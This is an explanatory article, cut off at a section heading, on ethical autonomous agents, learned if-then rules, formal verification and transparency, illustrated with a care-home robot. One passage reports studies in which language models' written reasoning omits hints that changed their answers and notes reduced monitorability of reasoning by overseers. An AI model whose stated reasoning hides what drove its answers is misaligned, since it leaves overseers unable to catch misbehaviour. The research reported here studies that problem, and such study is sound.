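# Transparent and Verifiable Learned Rules for Ethical Autonomous Agents

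## Ethical agents, learned rules and formal verification: the basics

Machine ethics is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build ethical decision-making into machines. Its main subject is the ethical autonomous agent, a robot or program that chooses actions without step-by-step human direction and is meant to respect ethical requirements. For example, a robot that reminds an elderly woman to take her tablets has to do so without waking her needlessly or pestering her after she has said no. Some researchers propose that such an agent should learn its behaviour as readable if-then rules, and that a computer program should then prove that the rules meet stated requirements. This section introduces the terms that the proposal takes from machine learning, logic and software engineering.

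Slavkovik's student tutorial *Automating Moral Reasoning* (2022) uses the usual computer-science definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A program's "sensors" may be no more than incoming data. Autonomy comes in degrees. A lift runs without an operator, but engineers have fixed all its responses in advance, so Slavkovik classes it as automatic rather than autonomous. An autonomous system works for long periods without oversight and uses the signals it receives to reason about what to do. Slavkovik considers its decisions moral when they have to take into account the objectives, preferences and constraints of others.

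### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor classified machines by how ethics enters their behaviour. At the low end are ethical impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them, such as a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. At the high end are full ethical agents, which have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the prime example. Research on ethical robots mostly concerns the kinds between these two.

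An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. Moor's examples are cash machines, which check the available funds and must pay out the right amount, and the devices that warn pilots when the ground is near. The designers did the ethical thinking, and the machine responds automatically. An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information itself in a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor described such agents as "acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics". He thought the field should aim for explicit agents because full ethical agents were too ambitious a goal and implicit ones were not ambitious enough.

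The line between implicit and explicit agents is not sharp. Moor allowed in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree. As Slavkovik points out, one also needs access to the program to tell which kind of agent one has. Suppose two robots both leave a sleeping patient alone. One has a switch that cuts off its loudspeaker whenever the bed sensor registers sleep. The other represents the harm of waking her and the harm of a missed dose, and compares them. On an ordinary night they act identically. Slavkovik also reports a refinement that she and two colleagues proposed, in which both kinds of agent can recognise that a situation calls for a moral decision. An implicit agent leaves that decision to a human operator or to information supplied in advance, while an explicit agent uses whatever autonomy it has to make the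 decision.

### Where the ethics comes from

How an agent acquires its ethics is a separate matter. The field still calls the approaches top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, as *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) did in its subtitle.

In a top-down approach, designers choose an ethical theory or a set of principles and program the agent to follow it. But philosophers did not write their principles for machines. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, argued that such principles often imply incompatible actions, or none at all.

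In a bottom-up approach, the agent learns to tell right from wrong from examples, rewards or experience. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, doubt that this spares designers the choice of an ethical theory. Somebody has to configure the learner to attend to certain features of the data and ignore others, and whoever configures it to record only the consequences of actions, never the motives behind them, has in effect taken a side in moral philosophy before training starts.

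A hybrid agent starts with some rules or values and modifies them as it learns. Charisi and colleagues also use "hybrid" for systems that combine logical and statistical methods. They suggest, for instance, a fixed policy for decisions in which someone might die, together with preferences learned from the owner for decisions that affect only the owner's autonomy.

Designers can use any of these approaches to build either an implicit or an explicit agent. An agent that learns from examples which choices are acceptable, without any notion of why, is a bottom-up implicit agent in Slavkovik's terms. Many rule-learning systems fit that description, even when their rules are readable. A person can read an ethical consideration into "if the person is asleep, do not remind", but the rule refers only to sleep and reminders.

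### A robot with four perceptions

A hypothetical assistant robot in a care home can perceive four conditions, each either true or false at any moment: medication is due, the person is asleep, there is an emergency, and the person has refused. A condition that is true or false of a situation is called a predicate. The robot has three actions: remind, wait, and call for help. Its designers write three rules.

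- If there is an emergency, call for help.
- If medication is due, and the person is not asleep, has not refused, and there is no emergency, remind.
- If neither of the rules above applies, wait.

These are symbolic rules, explicit if-then statements over named conditions. In logic programming, a style of programming in which the program consists of such statements, the conclusion stands first as the "head" of the rule and the conditions follow as its "body":

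remind ← medication due, not asleep, not refused, not emergency

*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes a family of languages in which "not" means that the condition can safely be assumed false. If the bed sensor fails and nothing else indicates sleep, the rule treats the person as awake.

Four true-or-false perceptions give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible situations, and the rules assign exactly one action to each.

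| Emergency | Medication due | Asleep | Refused | Number of situations | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | either | either | either | 8 | call for help |
| no | yes | no | no | 1 | remind |
| no | yes | no | yes | 1 | wait |
| no | yes | yes | either | 2 | wait |
| no | no | either | either | 4 | wait |

The robot's policy is the complete mapping from perceived situation to action. With three actions available in each of 16 situations, there are 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, possible policies, and the rules above specify one of them.

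The designers could instead have let the robot find a policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by numerical rewards. They might give it 10 points for calling help in an emergency, 1 point for a timely reminder, and minus 5 for waking someone. At first the robot acts more or less at random. After each action it updates an estimate of how much reward that action brings in that situation, and it gradually comes to prefer the action with the highest estimate. The result is a table of 48 numbers, one for each pairing of a situation with an action. A person can still read a table that size. With 30 perceptions, though, there would be more than a billion situations, and designers would usually replace the table with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a great many numerical weights that a reader cannot interpret. Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for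 RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe reinforcement learning as a recent trend in the design of moral agents that tends to leave moral philosophy aside.

A learned rule is a symbolic rule that an algorithm produces from cases, rewards or feedback, rather than one a programmer writes by hand. The best-known family of methods for learning such rules is inductive logic programming (ILP). The learner receives background knowledge, positive examples (situations in which reminding was right) and negative examples (situations in which it was wrong). It then searches for rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Dyoub and colleagues favour ILP for machine ethics because it can generalise from few examples, and agreed examples of right and wrong conduct are scarce.

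The toy robot already shows two limits. First, if the designers had given it no way to perceive refusal, no amount of training could have taught it to respect one. Second, a learned rule applies to more cases than those it was learned from. If a learner has met three of the eight emergency situations and concludes "if there is an emergency, call for help", that rule also determines what it does in the other five, where nobody has yet seen it act.

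### Verification, testing and validation

Suppose the care home requires that the robot never remind a person who is asleep. Before a program can use this requirement, someone must turn it into a specification, a precise, machine-readable statement of what the system must or must not do. Here, the specification is that in every situation where "asleep" is true, the action is not "remind".

Checking this by hand takes a minute. The person is asleep in eight of the 16 situations. In the four that are emergencies, the robot calls for help. In the other four it waits, whether or not medication is due and whether or not she has refused. It does not remind her in any of the eight, so the rules meet the specification.

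That is a small example of formal verification, which proves that a model of the system meets a specification in every case the model covers. For anything larger, a program carries out the verification. The most popular method, according to Charisi and colleagues, is model checking, in which the program checks the requirement against all possible executions of the system and returns a counterexample if it finds a failure. It checks executions because many requirements concern sequences of events. For example, a table of single moments cannot show whether a system obeys the rule "After a refusal, do not remind again until the next dose is due."

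Deleting the words "is not asleep" from the second rule produces a counterexample. The robot now reminds a sleeping person in exactly one situation, when medication is due, the person is asleep and has not refused, and there is no emergency. A full check will find this situation, but testing may miss it because it runs the system on only a selection of cases. A tester who tries five different situations at random will miss the fault about 69 per cent of the time (11 chances in 16). With 30 perceptions, the chance of missing it is much higher unless the tester has some idea where to look. However, a trial with a real robot, bed and sleeper tests the sensors and motors as well as the rules, so it may expose a fault that lies outside the model.

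Neither exercise settles whether the requirement was a good one. Validation means checking that a specification, or the rules themselves, express what people want. The care home's requirement looks humane, but it fails a resident who needs a drug at three in the morning and would much rather be woken than miss it. The robot lets her sleep, and the proof still holds. A robot that waits in all 16 situations, including emergencies, would also pass the check. In another row of the table, medication is due and the person is awake but has refused. The robot waits, as her wishes seem to require, and no nurse learns that she missed a dose. A theorem prover can't decide whether that is respect or neglect.

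Validation is the less settled part of the subject. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of existing systems, Nallur (2020) found no consensus on which ethical theory suits which domain and listed the objective validation of implemented ethics as an unresolved problem. Validation is at least manageable for a toy robot in a closed setting. *Yale Scientific* magazine uses a similar case, a robot caregiver whose patient refuses medication, as an example of an agent so limited that its designers can feasibly foresee every situation and program the response.

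Deontic logic is a family of logics for obligation, permission and prohibition, in which one can directly write "reminding a sleeping person is forbidden". Run-time enforcement means checking each proposed action against rules while the agent operates, and blocking or replacing those that fail. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) combined the two by placing an automated reasoner for a deontic logic inside the control loop of an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

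Charisi and colleagues observe that if the core of a system includes a non-symbolic learning procedure, its developers will need a symbolic representation of what it learned before they can carry out this sort of formal verification. If an agent learns rules instead, those rules are the symbolic representation.

### Transparency, explanation and the four demands

Transparency, interpretability and explainability are recurring terms in this literature, but authors use them inconsistently. A system is transparent if people can inspect how it reaches its decisions. Slavkovik adds that the information must be adequate for the person receiving it, so publishing the millions of weights in a neural network would do little to make it transparent to a patient. Interpretability usually means that a person can follow the decision procedure itself from input to output. A system is explainable if it can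 give the reasons for a particular decision in a form its audience can use.

A system can be interpretable without being explainable, and the reverse is also possible. The care robot's three rules are interpretable, but if the robot cannot tell the resident which rule it has just applied, it explains nothing to her. Conversely, a second program can write a fluent reason for the output of a neural network whose workings nobody can follow, but that reason may not match what the network did. Dyoub and colleagues state in a footnote that they use explainability, interpretability and comprehensibility interchangeably, as do others, so "explainable" may mean only that a system's rules are readable.

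Researchers make four demands of ethical autonomous agents. People should be able to inspect how the agent reaches its decisions. The agent should be able to explain a particular decision to the people who are affected by it or must answer for it. It should reason by drawing conclusions from represented facts and rules, including conclusions about situations nobody listed for it. And it should keep learning once it is in use, because residents, medicines and wishes change.

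In *Machine Ethics for Autonomous systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Oslo, Orten (2021) trained a simulated assistant robot on true-or-false perceptions. Orten lists reasoning, continuous learning and, "most importantly", transparency as properties argued to be critical for autonomous ethical agents. Orten also wanted the learned policy to be both explainable and interpretable.

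## Why transparency, explanation and explicit reasoning are demanded

Separate arguments support the properties on Orten's list. Someone can think that a regulator must be able to look inside a care robot without thinking that the robot owes residents explanations, and neither belief implies that the robot must reason. The objections also differ, and at least one is a reason to use readable rules but not to have the robot learn them.

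### Inspecting the agent

Several authors have contributed to the case for transparency. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Any agent that works in the real world will sometimes choose wrongly.
2. To prevent a wrong choice, or to stop it happening again, somebody has to find out what in the agent produces it.
3. Watching what the agent does is often not enough to find that out.
4. Therefore the people whose job is to prevent wrong choices must be able to inspect how the agent decides.

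Charisi and colleagues accept the first premise for every system that leaves the laboratory. Bickley and Torgler (2023), in *Cognitive architectures for artificial intelligence ethics*, expect future systems to face dilemmas that their creators did not foresee, and argue that people can correct a wrong choice only if they understand how the system made it. An example from Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, supports the third premise. A self-driving car might break the speed limit because it has the wrong limit, or because it has calculated that speeding briefly is the only way to avoid a crash. Someone watching from the roadside could not tell which had happened. Engineers would fix the first problem by repairing the map or the sign reader, while the second is a disagreement about what the car ought to do.

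Inspecting a rule can reveal some faults before anyone is hurt. A nurse who reads "if medication is due, remind" can see that nothing in the rule protects a sleeping resident. A neural network has no such rule to read. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. Developers generally find such mistakes only by extensive testing.

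Transparency also helps to settle who is responsible after an accident, although Charisi and colleagues warn that it is not the same as accountability. They propose an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, that would store the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning just before an accident. Lawyers and expert witnesses would need this record, the robot's ethical rules, and an account of how it applies them. Manufacturers may well refuse to release that account on the grounds that it is a trade secret.

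A regulator has to judge the robot before it goes on sale. Charisi and colleagues think this requires the robot's ethics to be written in readable code, and they imagine a standard "Ethics Markup Language" for this. This goes much further than requiring a flight recorder that logs sensor readings and internal scores. An investigator can learn a lot from such a log, whatever kind of program produced it, but a regulator who wants to read the ethics themselves is more or less asking for symbolic rules.

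The philosopher Alex John London denies that inspection is necessary. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he pointed out that doctors have long used treatments that work without knowing why. If trials show that an opaque program diagnoses a disease more accurately than a readable one, a hospital that chooses the readable program leaves some patients undiagnosed and sends others for needless tests. London's claim concerns fields where the underlying causes are poorly understood, including much of medicine. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues that human judgement is also opaque, since irrelevant features can sway a scientist's classifications without the scientist noticing, yet trusting that judgement can be rational.

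Buijsman replies that an accurate program does not guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually makes the decision using the program's output. In one of the experiments he reviews, participants trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5 per cent of the time on their own. With advice from a program that was right 86 per cent of the time, they were right 53.9 per cent of the time, since they mostly kept to their own answer when the program disagreed. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates. Those using a program that was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those using one that was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they put in less effort. These results weaken the assumption that better programs lead to better outcomes. They do not show that explanations would help, and Buijsman concedes that current explanations typically fall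 short. The results also do not apply to a robot that acts on its own decisions without a person reviewing them.

The case for transparency is stronger for ethical agents because nobody has agreed what accuracy means for them. A later biopsy can show whether a diagnosis was right, but no comparable test exists for a robot's decision to let a resident sleep through her dose. The closest is the "ethical Turing test" that Charisi and colleagues describe, in which a system and an ethicist resolve the same dilemmas and the system passes if its choices are similar enough. A high score would show that the robot agreed with that ethicist on those dilemmas, but not whether it relied on the right features or on others that happened to correlate with them in the test set.

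The comparison with human opacity also has a weak point. Charisi and colleagues note that people more or less share the same "hardware" and reasoning capabilities, whereas engineers can build machines in many different ways. A patient who trusts a new nurse can draw on a lifetime's experience of how people go wrong, but she has much less experience to draw on with a neural network.

London's argument also depends on the opaque program being more accurate. Buijsman reports that studies have found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the same case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A learned list of three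 short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. The data in that example consist of a few meaningful variables. A rule-based care robot would have similar data if another system had already converted its camera images into conditions such as "asleep".

### Explaining a choice

Dyoub and colleagues think that proof of good behaviour is not enough. Their argument matters here because it applies to a robot whose rules have already passed formal verification:

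1. People should rely on an autonomous agent only if their trust in it is justified.
2. Verified ethical behaviour does not by itself justify that trust.
3. The ability to explain decisions supplies what is missing.
4. Therefore an ethical agent needs a component that explains its decisions, alongside the one that makes them.

The case of the resident who sleeps through a dose she wanted while the proof still holds makes the second premise easy to accept. The third has less support. According to Dyoub and colleagues, an operator at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant ignored the automated system's advice to shut down because they did not trust it. The accident is evidence that a lack of trust can cause harm, but it does not show that trust which follows an explanation is justified, since people can be talked into trusting a bad system.

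The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson reach a similar conclusion with an argument that does not rely on trust. In *Machine Ethics* (2007), they argued that an ethical choice needs a justification, and that justifying it means appealing to an ethical principle. A machine that merely happens to do the right thing cannot do this, so a machine has to represent the principle explicitly to justify its choices. Charisi and colleagues report that a later system by the Andersons learned a principle from cases and explained its verdicts by referring to those cases.

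The two arguments call for different kinds of explanation. Dyoub and colleagues want a robot that can say "I generated this output because x, y, z", and they recommend logical rules because a rule's conditions cause its conclusion. This is true within the program, so "I waited because you were asleep" correctly reports what triggered the action. The Andersons would also want to hear why sleep counts against a reminder, for instance that waking the resident would do more harm than a late dose. The toy robot's three rules can supply the first kind of explanation but don't contain the information needed for the second.

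Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the duty to explain should attach to particular decisions rather than to the system that makes them. Nobody requires people to be able to explain every decision they make. They owe explanations for some decisions, such as refusing a loan, because of the context and the harm the decision may do. A general principle that AI must be explicable would therefore burden many harmless uses for no moral gain.

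Robbins also argues that an explanation lets someone accept, challenge or overrule a decision only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. If a bank learns that its program refused a loan because of the applicant's skin colour, the explanation is useful because the bank knows that skin colour must not count. But people who already have a list of acceptable considerations can write it into an ordinary program and do not need machine learning, which is the "catch" in his paper's title. He concludes that ordinary programs, not machine learning, should make decisions that call for explanation.

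Much of Robbins's argument supports symbolic rules, but it counts against learned ones, because on his view the care home should write the rules itself. The argument overlooks that people can know which considerations may count without knowing how to combine them. Nurses may agree that sleep, refusal and the importance of a drug all matter, yet be unable to say in advance how overdue a heart tablet must be before the robot should wake someone. A learner can use the agreed considerations as predicates and propose a rule that combines them, which the nurses then read and accept or reject. They may recognise a bad rule even if they could not have written a good one. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether people do catch bad rules by reading them.

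Some responses to Robbins are milder. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, treats explicability as a prima facie duty, meaning one that binds unless a weightier duty overrides it. It serves the warranted trust of the people a decision affects and the autonomy of the people who make it. Buijsman agrees with Robbins that the decision is what needs explaining, and suggests giving opaque programs a supporting role, so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to the programs' workings. This is sensible in a bank or a clinic, but of little use for a robot alone with a resident at night, because there is no human decision to explain. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* instead recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, on the grounds that the explanations people want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from the systems.

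Rudin's argument is strongest where extraction is difficult. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers and distinguishes policies that are interpretable by design, such as a set of rules, from explanations that a separate method produces after training. One common method of the latter kind trains a second, readable policy to imitate the opaque one. Rudin objects that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because one that matched the original model everywhere would make that model unnecessary. In some cases, then, the explanation describes a decision process that the original model does not use.

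Suppose a neural network chooses the care robot's actions in its 16 situations, and a set of imitation rules explains them. The rules agree with the network in 15 situations, a seemingly excellent score of 94 per cent. In the sixteenth, a dose is due while the resident is asleep. The network reminds her, but according to the explanation the robot never reminds a sleeping resident, so anyone who reads only the explanation would approve the robot.

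Charisi and colleagues argue that a friendly explanation of a very complex system has to be "a partially inaccurate simplification or a complete lie", because a decision may depend on a million weighted features and a person can take in only a few. They compare such an explanation to telling a child that babies come from the store. Rules that determine the agent's behaviour avoid this particular problem if they are few and short, but a list of several thousand would bring it back because someone would have to summarise them.

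### Reasoning about cases nobody listed

The demand for explicit reasoning starts from the variety of situations in which an agent has to act:

1. Neither designers nor training will have covered every situation an agent meets.
2. Ethical rules have exceptions, and the duties they express sometimes conflict.
3. An agent that can only repeat stored responses cannot work out what to do in a new situation, an exception or a conflict.
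4. Therefore an ethical agent must draw conclusions from facts and rules that it represents explicitly.

According to Dyoub and colleagues, ethical rules are commonly understood as default rules, which apply unless there is an exception. For example, the rule "Do not enter a resident's room without permission" no longer applies if the resident has fallen. Ordinary deductive logic handles exceptions badly because adding a fact never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore use non-monotonic logics, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion.

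The argument does not yet justify requiring explicit rules, because a neural network also does more than repeat stored responses. It generalises to inputs that were not in its training data. Anyone who demands explicit rules has to show that this kind of generalisation is not good enough for ethics.

In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) tried to show this for inverse reinforcement learning. This method observes someone's behaviour, infers the rewards that would make that behaviour sensible, and gives those rewards to the agent. Its supporters hoped that a machine could use it to learn human values that nobody had managed to write down.

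One difficulty is that the method copies whatever it observes. Arnold and colleagues imagine a shopper who values a 30-dollar trinket at 60 dollars. Buying it brings a net gain of 30. Stealing it brings 60, minus a penalty of 100 if the shopper is caught. Leaving aside a small charge for time spent in the shop, theft has the higher expected gain whenever the chance of being caught is below 30 per cent. A reward-driven shopper will then steal, and an apprentice that learns from this shopper will too. Arnold and colleagues admit that any learning by observation has this weakness. They add that the apprentice is hard to correct afterwards, for example by talking to it, because the inferred rewards are opaque.

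Good behaviour also doesn't show which norm the agent is following. When a patient is in pain, one carer may call a nurse and another may hold the patient's hand, though both follow the same norm. Someone who assesses an action ethically wants to know the agent's intention, its reasons, the norm it was following, and what it would have done in other circumstances. A function that assigns numbers to situations does not represent these separately, so people cannot inspect them or correct one that the agent has misunderstood. Arnold and colleagues also point out that norms exist partly so that nobody has to try everything. A robot, for example, should not need trial and error to learn that stabbing people is wrong.

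Their formal argument concerns norms that depend on the past. In an example with the same structure as theirs, a robot carries medicine along a corridor between a pharmacy and a resident's room. It must go to the room if it came from the pharmacy, and to the pharmacy if it came from the room. If the robot perceives only that it is in the corridor, the right action alternates while the perceived situation stays the same. For any reward function over such situations, there is a best policy that assigns one fixed action to each situation, so in the corridor it always turns the same way. A robot that always turns towards the room gets there once, then turns straight back each time it leaves. Choosing at random does better but still goes wrong at least half the time. No reward function over such situations, however it is inferred, can therefore capture the correct behaviour.

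*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) tested the point on a simulated care robot. At each time step, the patient has a 10 per cent chance of signalling consent to care and a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing it. The robot must give care if and only if the last signal was consent. At each step it perceives whether it gave care at the previous step and whether there is a signal now. The robot was trained by inverse reinforcement learning on 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each. Over 500 trials, it took the wrong action in 30 to 70 per cent of time steps.

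The experiment is weaker evidence than those figures suggest, although the corridor argument does not share its flaw. Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the failure to missing memory, because the robot does not perceive the patient's current wish. But the robot does perceive its own previous action, so once the first signal had arrived, it could satisfy the norm without further memory by following the rule "carry on as before unless there is a new signal". The failure more likely comes from the form of the rewards, which in this experiment depended only on the robot's situation and not on its choice of action. Because signals arrive with the same probability whatever the robot does, rewards of that form favour the same action everywhere, either always caring or never caring. Such a robot would be wrong about half the time, as happened in the experiment.

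Kasenberg and colleagues propose that a robot learn a norm as a formula about time, which includes the memory the norm requires. The more obvious approach is to let the robot perceive more, such as where it has just come from, but they argue that designers who knew which parts of the past mattered would already know the norm and would not need to learn it. Recording the whole past would not work either, because the robot would never be in the same situation twice and could not generalise from one to another. They concede that somebody still has to supply the conditions from which the formula is built.

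Arnold and colleagues reject the idea that preferences inferred from behaviour are enough, but they don't reject learning itself. They want explicit norms to constrain a reinforcement learner, and expect it to acquire some of those norms by observation or from instructions in ordinary language.

The most ambitious programme for explicit reasoning is an older one, set out in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006). It aims for robots that take only permissible actions and can prove that an action is permissible, obligatory or forbidden, with a proof that people can put into ordinary English. As Dyoub and colleagues describe it, the method encodes a deontic logic in an interactive theorem prover. In the worked example, two agents are in charge of two patients, one on life support and the other on very costly pain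 medication. The agents could end the life support to obtain organs for five other people, and could delay the medication to save money. The prover works out what follows from each of several candidate ethical codes, ranging from a harsh utilitarian code under which the agents do both to a benevolent one under which they do neither. The results inform the choice of the code that should govern the robots. If the automated reasoning fails while a robot is at work, the robot should stop and ask a human.

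Such a proof shows the consequences of a code before anyone is subject to it, but it cannot establish which code is right. Dyoub and colleagues add that deontic logic suits ethical systems built on permissions and prohibitions better than those that judge acts by their consequences.

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) tries to avoid choosing an ethical theory. Dargasz argues that rewards tie an agent to theories that judge actions by their outcomes, while strict rules tie it to theories of duty. People often manage without either kind of theory by recognising reasons and ranking them. For example, a delivery robot that must cross a narrow bridge may have a reason to rescue someone who is drowning and a reason not to push past someone standing on the bridge. Each reason becomes a default rule that derives an obligation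 from a fact, and a priority between the rules determines which obligation the robot follows when it cannot meet both. A human "moral judge" corrects the robot case by case, and the robot responds by adding a missing reason or changing a priority.

Dargasz claims three benefits for an agent that acts on reasons in this way. It can earn a kind of trust, because it is reliably competent and consistently willing, though its willingness comes from its design rather than a motive. It has "moral robustness", meaning that its conduct does not change in morally significant ways when only morally insignificant details change. And its actions are justifiable if good reasons sufficiently support them. This third benefit depends on the agent having learned sound reasons and sensible priorities, which acting for reasons does not guarantee. Fixed priorities also ignore probability. A robot that always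 puts rescue first will do so whether the chance of knocking someone off the bridge is 1 per cent or 90 per cent. Dargasz acknowledges that neglecting consequences and their probabilities is a problem for the approach.

A more general objection is that symbolic reasoning is worst at handling the unexpected situations that motivate its use. Charisi and colleagues regard symbolic methods as best suited to limited domains where designers can predict the context, because someone has to encode every piece of common sense by hand and because reasoning takes more computation as the language becomes more expressive. This objection weakens the case for explicit reasoning but does not defeat it. Explicit rules can settle combinations of known conditions that nobody listed, such as an emergency that begins while a resident is asleep and has refused her tablets. But if the robot has no predicate for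 "distressed", inference will not help it respond when it finds her in tears.

### Language models that write out their reasoning

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, seem to offer all of this without any symbolic rules. Many now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In plain English, they can weigh duties, name exceptions and discuss situations no designer anticipated, such as a resident in tears. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects what led to the answer. Faithful reasoning meets much of the demand for explanation and explicit reasoning, but unfaithful reasoning is another after-the-fact explanation, so Rudin's objection applies to it.

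Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In the remaining cases, the models gave other reasons for their answers.

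Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), tested models without giving them hints. They asked separately whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument for each answer. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini and well under one per cent for the best models in the study.

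The evaluation organisation METR argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that simple hints make the problem look worse than it is. When its researchers used hints so complex that a model had to work through them in writing, the models almost always revealed that they were using them. This is only partly reassuring for a care robot. Deciding whether to wake a sleeping resident takes little calculation, so a model could probably do it without writing anything down, and written reasons are least dependable in such cases. All three studies used models that developers have since replaced. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability, meaning that an overseer was less able to detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning.

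If a robot selects an action by executing a readable rule, that rule is necessarily a faithful explanation of what triggered the action. This is a real but narrow advantage over written reasoning. A language model may still be better at discussing whether the trigger was a good one.

### What IEEE 7001 and the AI Act require

IEEE 7001 is a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, which the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021. It defines transparency as the transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and presented in a form meaningful to the recipient. It sets out levels from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Developers can use the levels to specify how transparent a new system should be or to assess an existing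 one.

For users, the lower levels require documentation and interactive training material. Level 3 requires a function that briefly explains what the system has just done, and level 4 requires one that explains what it would do in a given situation. These functions closely resemble two that Charisi and colleagues had proposed for care robots, a "Why did you do that?" button and a way to ask "What would you do?" One of those colleagues, the roboticist Alan Winfield, later helped to draft the standard. The levels do not require a rule-based model. A neural network with a separate explanation program could qualify if its explanations gave the actual causes of its behaviour, which is difficult to achieve.

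Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to make them "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, which here would be the care home and not the resident. The provider must also supply clear instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy, known risks, the arrangements for human oversight and, where applicable, its technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The phrase "where applicable" means that some systems may lack this ability. Article 13 does not specify a modelling technique, so a provider can use learned rules, a neural network or any other method that meets these requirements.

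Article 86, a separate provision, is closer to what Dyoub and colleagues and the Andersons want. It gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This wording also fits Robbins's view that the decision is what should be explained, and a human can provide that explanation.

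Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety law already regulates.

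## Learning ethical rules from cases judged by people

Neither IEEE 7001 nor the AI Act prescribes a method, so developers can ask people to judge particular cases and use a program to find rules that agree with their judgments. Nurses who cannot state a general rule about reminders then only have to decide what the robot should do for one resident on one night.

### How ILP finds a rule

Suppose the nurses want the care robot to learn when to remind a resident to take her medication. They judge four situations, none of them an emergency. They approve of a reminder when medication is due and the resident is awake and has not refused it. They disapprove if she is asleep, if she is awake but has refused, or if no medication is due. The approved reminder is a positive example, and the other three are negative examples.

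The learner also receives background knowledge, which is a set of facts and rules it assumes are true. One such rule might be that a resident is asleep if the bed sensor registers her weight and slow breathing. The learner can then use "asleep" as a condition, although the sensors measure only weight and breathing.

Next, the designers limit which rules the learner may consider. Here they allow any rule that concludes "remind" from the robot's four conditions. A rule can require a condition to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible rules.

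The learner then searches these rules for one that fits. In their survey of the field, Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, distinguish several ways of searching. A top-down learner starts with the most general rule and makes it more specific. The most general rule here is "always remind", which covers the positive example but also all three negative ones. Adding "medication is due" excludes the case in which nothing was due, "not asleep" excludes the sleeping resident, and "not refused" excludes the resident who had refused. The learner stops with this rule:

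remind ← medication due, not asleep, not refused

The rule is complete because it covers every positive example, and consistent because it covers no negative one. A bottom-up learner would start from the positive example with all its conditions and remove the unnecessary ones.

The designers' rule in the first section had a further condition, "not emergency". Only two of the 81 rules fit the nurses' verdicts, and they differ only in whether they include that condition. The learner was never shown an emergency, so it can't tell from the verdicts which of the two is right. If it prefers shorter rules, it will pick the one without the condition, and the robot will offer tablets to a resident who is choking. One verdict on such an emergency would prevent this, but someone has to think to ask for it.

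### GenEth and the car that may take control

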